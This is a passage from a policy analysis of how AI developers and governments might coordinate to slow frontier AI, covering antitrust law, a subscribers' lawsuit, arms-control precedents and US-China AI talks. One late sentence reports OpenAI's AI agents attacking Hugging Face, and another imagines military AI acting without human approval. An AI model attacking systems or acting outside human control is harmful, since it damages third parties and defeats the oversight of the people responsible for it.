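Sharing test results carries the least legal risk. If one company warns others about a new way to bypass safeguards, each can still decide what to build and when to sell it. The risk grows if the warning also reveals an unreleased model's abilities or launch date, because rivals could use that information to compete less aggressively.

Common standards are riskier because companies can use them to keep competitors out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people who voted against approving plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. AI developers could similarly set a common safety threshold that their own models meet more easily than a rival's. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article, makes this argument about existing joint testing arrangements.

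Agreeing on a rate of progress carries the most legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Regulators have acted against agreements to slow innovation before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay anti-pollution equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Those agreements held back safer technology, whereas a pacing agreement would be meant to give safety research time to catch up. Still, the cases show why courts distrust competitors who say they have good technical reasons to slow down together.

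### Would a waiver solve the problem?

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time owe only actual rather than triple damages if they lose. The act would suit a joint laboratory for safety research. But it generally does not protect terms that restrict members' other research, and a pacing agreement is meant to impose such restrictions.

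Companies also lack official guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into replacing them, but they had issued no replacement by July. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the agencies use new guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about how the agencies would treat them, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

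Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. He is right about embedded evaluators, which each company can admit on its own, but probably wrong about a shared limit on progress. A waiver only for conversations would not be enough for a shared limit, because the companies would also need permission to act on what they agreed.

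The White House accord's clause on regular meetings does not waive antitrust law, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary document. Having officials attend the meetings does not give the companies immunity either. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that officials had known of their plan and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

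Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer a way to protect an agreement to slow down. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. These conditions would also be sensible for an agreement to slow AI development. But the president would first have to find a direct threat to national defence, and Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

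### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI) and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

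The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint accuses the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (ETV Bharat, 2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Yet they cite the employees' July statement as early evidence of coordination, which is odd because the signatories were asking the government to act. American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together.

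The public evidence of an agreement looks thin. Federal courts require plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by rivals. The chief executives praised the same essay on the same day, but they announced no common limit or date. Altman's only definite promise was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict what OpenAI can sell. The plaintiffs would have a better case if private messages showed that the companies had agreed to more than they announced. The plaintiffs will probably want to examine the safety work that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been doing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

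Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation because the potential damages are large. If slower progress made a subscription worth $2 less per month to each of 20 million subscribers, they would lose $240 million in six months. A court that found a violation would award triple that amount, or $720 million.

### Would a slowdown protect the largest companies?

Many critics think the companies want protection from competition. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused them of using safety as a pretext to "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, calls Amodei's plan a case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies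 have raised similar doubts about the proposed antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

The worry about costs is reasonable. If evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend half. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would also stop participants from releasing the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. This would hurt companies that compete by giving their models away.

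Legislators can reduce the first problem by exempting developers far from the frontier, as OpenAI recommended in 2023. The effect on competition also depends on the kind of limit. Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. A cap on capability would stop the leaders first and let the others catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead. A waiting period that applied to everyone would be more likely to preserve the current ranking.

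But a cap can benefit the leaders at their customers' expense. If they all stop at the same level, each can spend less on research without fear of being overtaken, and customers may pay the same price for products that improve more slowly. Any slowdown, including one that Congress orders, would cause some of that loss. The best reply to the cartel objection is therefore to let someone other than the companies set the limit. Felstead, who wants a legal route for joint pauses, opposes a general exemption and argues that any narrow one needs conditions to stop companies using it as cover for ordinary collusion. For example, a narrow exemption could exclude any discussion of prices or customers and expire unless the government renewed it.

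## What does arms control show about pauses, joint tests and escape clauses?

Governments don't need an antitrust exemption to slow down together, and they have made agreements to limit weapons for more than a century. Four of these agreements depended on arrangements that AI companies and states have since adopted or proposed: a mutual pause without inspections, an escape clause, a joint test, and a ban that nobody could verify.

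### The nuclear test pause of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. The three governments stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, but they never signed an agreement to pause. Each government made its own promises and left itself a way to resume testing.

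| Date | Who | Promise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | Soviet Union | Stop testing | Other powers continue testing |
| 22 August 1958 | United States, with Britain | Stop for one year once talks begin on 31 October | Soviet tests |
| August 1959 | United States and Britain | Extend the halt | The end of the year |
| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | Not resume | The Western powers resume |
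| 29 December 1959 | United States | Announce any resumption in advance | No condition stated |

The first Soviet promise failed within months. The United States carried out more than thirty tests between late April and late July, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said these released his country from its promise. He also dismissed the American offer of a one-year halt, in remarks that a Soviet diplomat sent to the United Nations (Arkadev, 1958, *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*). He said it took exactly a year to prepare the next series of tests. A country could therefore keep such a promise without delaying its weapons programme.

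Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the Western promise applied only while the Soviet Union set off no explosions that Western instruments could detect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through more tests before the talks opened, and the Soviet Union tested twice more just afterwards. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) said that these two tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". Britain did the same.

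That decision probably saved the pause. A grim trigger would have ended it in the first week, but Eisenhower's restraint gave the Soviet Union time to stop testing. None of the three governments is known to have tested a nuclear weapon for almost 34 months after that, although they had no inspectors on one another's territory and by 1960 the United States had promised only to give notice before resuming tests. During the pause, scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments that each released less nuclear energy than the energy in a pound of high explosive. The US government did not count these as tests.

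The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and set off its first explosion on 1 September. The United States and Britain had not resumed, so on a plain reading, the Soviet Union's 1959 pledge did not allow it to test. Soviet officials pointed to France, a NATO member that had begun testing in 1960 and had never joined the pause. The pledge, as quoted in *Atom Tests* (The Press, 1959), referred only to "the Western Powers", which left room for this excuse. An AI pause among four companies would have the same weakness if a fifth kept training and the agreement did not specify whose conduct mattered.

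The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) judged that Soviet military leaders increasingly wanted tests, especially for defences against missiles, and that the Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a political motive. France was therefore probably not the main reason the Soviet Union resumed testing. The CIA also thought Soviet leaders had waited for the United States to resume first and take the blame. When that didn't happen, they probably decided in late July to go ahead, by which time preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months.

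These preparations gave the Soviet Union a head start. It carried out more than 40 tests in two months, mostly in the atmosphere. The United States tested underground within about two weeks, but did not begin a new atmospheric series until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. In a televised address (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962), President Kennedy explained part of the delay by saying that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

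An AI company would have less trouble staying ready to resume work, because its engineers can work on other models and its chips can serve customers during a pause. This makes a pause less risky for an honest company but also easier to abandon.

More inspections might not have saved the moratorium. Negotiators argued for years about how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on the ground. The Americans started from 20 visits a year and later considered as few as five, while the Soviets offered two or three. Those visits would have caught secret explosions, but the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. To get a useful warning, the Americans needed to see preparations at the test sites. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he had another reason to refuse inspectors, who "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

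In 1963 the three governments avoided the dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each could detect explosions from outside the others' territory. They did not ban underground tests. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but they also say it helped the arms race by making underground tests routine.

### The naval escape clause of 1936

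The Second London Naval Treaty limited the size of warships and guns. Japan walked out of the conference in January 1936, and only the United States, Britain and France signed the treaty that March. Because Japan, the country that worried them most, had refused to join, they included several ways to loosen the limits.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but one escape clause would automatically raise the gun limit to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Another let a party build large cruisers if it believed that another country's construction materially affected its security. That party had to notify the others and give its reasons, and they then gained the same right.

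The broadest clause, Article 25, applied if a country outside the treaty built ships beyond the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others how far it meant to depart from the treaty and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departure as small as possible, and it could go ahead after three months. These terms are much stricter than those in the AI companies' policies, none of which requires advance notice or consultation with rivals.

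Japan let the April 1937 deadline pass, so the gun limit rose. Britain could not take advantage of the higher limit because it had laid down its first two new battleships that January and had to order their guns before Japan answered. All five ships of the class therefore carried 14-inch guns. The Americans started later and armed their next battleships with 16-inch guns. An escape clause that takes effect on a fixed date helps a party that can wait until then.

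In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building bigger ships. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that Japan refused to answer, because a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy. The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938) reports that Britain and the United States formally invoked the clause on 1 April, saying Japan had given no assurance that it would respect the limits. On 30 June the three parties signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons, but Britain said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being.

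By then Japan had been building the battleship *Yamato* for almost eight months. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, and its 18-inch guns fired shells roughly twice as heavy as those of the new British ships. The three governments had correctly guessed that Japan was exceeding the limits but badly underestimated by how much, so they raised their own limit too little to match the *Yamato*.

It was even harder to respond to a state that accepted the limits and then cheated. Germany told Britain that its battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, but it displaced almost 42,000. The naval history site Navy General Board notes that accusing another government of a violation was a serious diplomatic step and required solid evidence, which nobody had. The parties therefore had clearer grounds to act against Japan, an outsider that stayed silent, than against a member that lied.

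The clause probably did more to preserve the agreement than to weaken it. Japan's programme did not depend on it, and Britain and the United States would probably not have stayed at 35,000 tons while Japan built without limits. Without the clause, they would have had to withdraw or fall behind. With it, they kept a common limit and went on exchanging building plans until war began in September 1939, when Britain and France suspended their obligations under a separate clause. But the limit no longer restrained anyone much. The next American battleships, the *Iowa* class, were designed for the full 45,000 tons.

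### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both later said they would respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty for 16 years because they could not agree on how to check compliance.

The parties had planned to rely on seismology, which estimates the size of an explosion from the tremors it causes. The relation is roughly

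m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude of the tremor, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rocks under the test site. Later calibrations give b as about 0.75 for both main sites, and a as about 4.05 for Nevada but 4.45 for Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, where the ground carries seismic waves better. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons therefore produced a magnitude of about 6.08. Someone who used the Nevada formula would conclude that it had been over 500 kilotons.

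American experts knew about the difference but disagreed about its size. The US government put the error of seismic estimates at about a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons could come from a test of anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations and wanted to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons on site.

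The Americans' preferred method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole next to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and a more powerful explosion crushed it faster. Instruments measured how quickly the cable shortened by sending electrical pulses down it and timing their return. The US government said this was accurate to within about 30%, so a reading of 150 kilotons meant roughly 115 to 195.

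In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one explosion at its own test site and one at the other's. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two governments had agreed to test the methods that each proposed (Reagan Library, 1988). After the second test, the US government said the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

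The US government had been promoting CORRTEX for years, so its verdict was not neutral. The experiment also helped supporters of seismology, because measuring one explosion directly lets scientists calibrate their seismic formula for others at the same site. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that used both methods and allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December.

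Once both governments wanted to settle the matter, the experiment removed a technical objection and gave scientists practice at working on each other's most secret sites. It did not create the political will for an agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985.

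Joint tests of AI models have so far lacked the written limit that made this one so useful. The scientists knew that they had to tell 150 kilotons from 200. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, no agreement depended on the scores. In a closer parallel, two developers would agree on a limit for training, let each other measure one declared run with power sensors and network taps, and compare the readings with the true figure. They would learn how large a breach their instruments could miss, before either had to accuse the other.

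### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to Milton Leitenberg's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). He added that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, just before it signed.

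The Soviet bioweapons programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, including a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and a complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

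The first senior scientist to defect from the Soviet biological weapons programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. Biopreparat alone is thought to have employed about 30,000 people, which over 14 years works out to roughly one such defector per 420,000 person-years. Most staff knew only part of the programme, and the Soviet Union punished disclosure severely. Whistleblowers are far more likely in a Californian company, but an AI agreement with an authoritarian state should not rely on whistleblowers there.

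The denials continued even after the defection. The American and British governments confronted Moscow in May 1990. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), a Biopreparat official took a prepared denial to the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that Russia says it has no such programme now, but Western governments still have doubts.

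Without verification, an honest country also could not prove its innocence. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. But American intelligence had also fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Inspections could have let the Soviet Union check whether they had.

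Inspectors might not have found the Soviet biological weapons programme quickly, because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any treaty was likely to give them, but they still took about four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Inspectors of AI training would face a similar problem.

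### Do states only promise what they would do anyway?

Most governments usually obey most of their treaties. In the early 1990s Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that when governments fail to comply, the cause is usually unclear wording, a lack of resources or the time it takes to make changes, and rarely deliberate cheating. On this view, help and discussion work better than penalties.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments mostly sign treaties that require them to change little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements make cheating more rewarding, so they need stronger enforcement.

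Suppose 60 countries would avoid some activity even without a treaty. All 60 sign a treaty against it, along with 10 reluctant countries, five of which comply. The treaty's compliance rate is 93%, but it changed the behaviour of only five countries.

In the repeated game between two AI companies, a stricter agreement could be harder to sustain because it could make a secret lead more valuable. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a payoff from cheating of 5 per period, the companies could sustain pacing with a detection lag of up to six periods. If a stricter agreement raised that payoff to 7, they could sustain it with a lag of only up to three.

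Later researchers tried to separate the effect of a promise from the choice to make it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were less likely to do so. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the fund had encouraged countries to make the promise when they already looked likely to keep it, and that most of the effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries that had and had not made the promise, and still found an effect. Promises therefore seem able to change behaviour, but by less than raw compliance rates imply.

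The arms-control cases also show selection, meaning that states tend to join agreements they would find easy to keep. The United States gave up little by signing the biological weapons ban, since it had already ended its programme. Japan, which the naval limits would have constrained most, refused to sign. But selection doesn't fit the case of the Soviet Union, which signed the biological weapons ban in 1972 while preparing to break it. When nobody can check compliance, a treaty attracts governments that plan to cheat as well as those that don't mind complying.

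A promise is better evidence of restraint if keeping it means interrupting work already under way. The United States stopped nuclear testing in October 1958 with a series unfinished, which is better evidence of its intentions than its signature on the biological weapons ban. The equivalent for AI would be a company stopping a training run after buying the chips and setting a release date.

### Is AI harder to check than nuclear weapons?

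Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the two problems have much in common. In both, inspectors must check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, outwit well-funded cheats and keep track of items with peaceful uses across a whole country. International inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear reactors, so the involvement of companies is not new. The practical differences cut both ways:

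| Task | Nuclear weapons | AI | AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a breach from abroad | A large test shakes instruments thousands of kilometres away | A training run sends out no such signal | Harder |
| Track the main ingredient | Few plants make weapons-grade uranium or plutonium | Few companies make the best chips, but they sell millions | Harder after sale |
| Confirm destruction | Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile | A hidden copy of a model's weights fits on a few drives | Much harder |
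| Reconstruct past activity | A warhead keeps no log | A chip could record what it has run | Potentially easier |
| Respond in time | Preparing a test series took about a year | 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month | Harder |

Baker adds that states would probably accept only checks on AI that are cheaper and less intrusive than those they accepted for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. He expected this to change if the dangers became more pressing. The incidents of 2026 have made them so, but no government has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

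He is fairly hopeful that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Developers of the technology would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would need to start a partial inspection system early, with legal powers to close its gaps once there is the political will. The 1988 experiment supports this advice. American laboratories already had a working CORRTEX when Gorbachev came to power, so the two governments could try it at each other's test sites within four years. Nobody yet has an equally well-tested device for measuring a rival's training run.

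## Can the United States and China make AI commitments that hold?

The United States and China have made each other a few promises about AI since 2024, but none limits training or allows inspections.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. For the United States this promise was shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because it restated a policy the country had held since at least 2022. The statement also set no rule for AI in attack-warning systems, where a faulty model could mislead the person deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

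The next agreement came out of trade negotiations. In September 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments describe the results differently:

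| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A channel for "super intelligence" incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| November 2026 | Humans always take part in military decisions, and AI never takes major military action by itself | The two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

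The September difference is mostly about Trump's preferred name for the technology, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The November difference matters more. The American version comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), while China's foreign ministry did not mention any limit on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). If a Chinese system later acted alone, the United States could not point to a Chinese statement that ruled it out.

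The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it happened or what it produced.

### Secret breaches and military advantage

A government can abandon an agreement over a suspected breach, even if none occurred. Neither country could yet detect a small, carefully hidden training run in the other, so each would have to judge the other's compliance from its general conduct. They would probably judge each other harshly. The US Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets, an accusation that China's commerce ministry says has no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. American officials who think Chinese companies already evade American rules will probably expect them to evade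 a limit on training.

Restraint is riskier in military use because a side that waits for an officer's approval may lose an engagement if its opponent's system can respond in seconds. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the Shenzhen understanding or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Suppose a system proposes 200 targets in an eight-hour shift and one officer approves them all. The officer would have an average of 2.4 minutes for each, but the records would show that a human took part in every decision. Both governments could therefore honour Bessent's wording while leaving most of the judgment to machines.

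### Chips as an obstacle and as leverage

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with American headquarters, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and on 1 December it called such rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development.

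According to Mint, Bessent's department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent is therefore asking China to cooperate on AI safety while helping to restrict the chips it needs. Amodei wants the United States to do both, seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He can argue that a secure lead gives American companies room to slow down. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly says that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more leeway to approve talks.

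But the controls also give China a reason to distrust any limit the United States proposes. If both countries agreed to increase their computing power at the same rate, the American lead would last as long as the agreement. A fixed ceiling would let China catch up, so the two governments would probably want different rules even if they agreed about the danger.

The United States could also trade chips for AI commitments. In September 2025 it extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered a month later with sweeping controls on rare earths, which American industry needs, and both sides then suspended their measures. That truce, now extended to 10 January 2027, has lasted because each side can see a breach quickly and hurt the other in return. An AI agreement would have a similar penalty if the United States sold China chips in instalments and stopped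 when inspectors found a violation. Today's controls can't work this way, because the United States has not said which AI safety commitments would earn China more chips.

### What one president signs, the next can cancel

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for these reports in September 2024 but never completed them. Trump needed nobody's consent to revoke the order, and did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

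Some of the work survived, including the US AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials and companies both found that testing useful, whereas few companies had wanted the reporting duty. A foreign government might conclude that an American commitment lasts longer if it creates an office, contract or practice that someone in Washington wants to keep.

Chinese strategists seem to reason this way. Many of them expect American hostility to return after Trump leaves office, if not before, and want practical achievements that future American leaders might preserve, according to Minval Politika's summary of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an agreement that took a year to negotiate would have only about 13 months under the president who signed it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and William Yang of the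 International Crisis Group told CNA that "the window to really preserve this detente is closing".

A treaty would be harder to make, since it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, but not much harder to leave. Presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking the Senate. Congress could make a commitment firmer by writing its domestic part into law, such as a duty on companies to report incidents. A president could not repeal that law alone.

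China's commitments can also lapse, even though it has had the same leader since 2012. It suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Contacts remained limited even then. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it in the same way.

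### Who speaks for each side?

American companies and President Trump have given China conflicting signals. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on the pace of AI. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow measures meant to control or stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. But that same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation, CNA reports.

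Trump could accept a warning system while rejecting a slowdown, so these positions don't quite contradict each other. But the companies can't commit the United States to anything, and his remarks suggest he would not do so on their behalf. His cabinet's dispute over chips adds to the confusion. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

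Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished the most detailed Chinese description of what the dialogue should achieve. It came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, and cites a person involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. China also wants other countries to have a voice.

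These aims address the right weaknesses, particularly the last aim, on reporting, because the September agreement has no known penalty. They also serve China's interests, because a multilateral forum would dilute American influence and none of the published aims would slow Chinese developers. Trump's remark about "globalist regulation" suggests that he would reject such a forum.

Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, argues that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), but such an exchange would not require developers to test. Requiring tests would be a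 bigger change for the United States, because China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, although that assessment mainly covers their content.

### Three designs for a larger agreement

Researchers have already drafted much more ambitious terms. The strictest detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these terms:

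- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Runs above 10²² need monitoring.
- **Inspection.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a registered, monitored site. Inspectors can also investigate suspected secret sites.
- **Breach.** Other members may respond with measures that start with sanctions and extend, in extreme cases, to sabotage or military force.
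- **Withdrawal.** A state must give 12 months' notice and help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

The draft's limit on clusters is consistent with its limit on training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft also bans some research so that better algorithms don't make the training limit less effective.

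Requiring notice of withdrawal would achieve little by itself, because a state that kept 100,000 chips could train a model of 10²⁴ operations within seven hours of its notice expiring. Under the draft's withdrawal term, a government can therefore leave the agreement but does not regain the ability that the agreement took away. This term may stop governments from joining, because one that later decided the danger was exaggerated could not easily change course.

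Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a less drastic plan in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would require close oversight of training above a threshold instead of banning it. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of each developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The plan would let useful work continue, but it relies on powers the American institute lacks. Each government would also have to let a network that includes its rival pause development at its own companies.

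Aarne and Petrie let governments choose the limit and focus on enforcing it through secure chips. In one version, the chips only certify what they have run, and other states have to respond to any breach. In another, the chips themselves enforce agreed rules. Updates to those rules would expire after a time and the chips would fall back to a baseline set, so a government that stopped cooperating would probably not gain unrestricted chips. To escape the rules, it would have to tamper with the hardware or build new chips, which would give other states time to respond. The weakness is that neither the United States nor China yet trusts such a chip.

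The Straits Times quotes Chan as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump's statements and the lack of any tested way to inspect a rival's data centres support his view.

### What could the two countries keep without much trust?

A commitment to notify each other of AI incidents is the most promising because both governments lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it is unclear how the United States would convince China that it was not behind the attack.

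A denial would be weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny attacking. An early warning is better evidence. Suppose Chinese officials would otherwise think an accident and an attack equally likely. The United States might warn them before they notice anything in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, since a warning helps the victim stop an attack. An early warning should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 92%. These percentages are invented, but the benefit clearly depends on how quickly the warning arrives.

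The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions are whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". An American official can pass on only what companies have reported. Companies have often reported late, and reports under SB 53 go to a California agency, usually within 15 days. A promise to notify China within 24 hours would therefore need a federal rule requiring companies to report faster. China already requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours, but its government might not want to share embarrassing reports with the United States.

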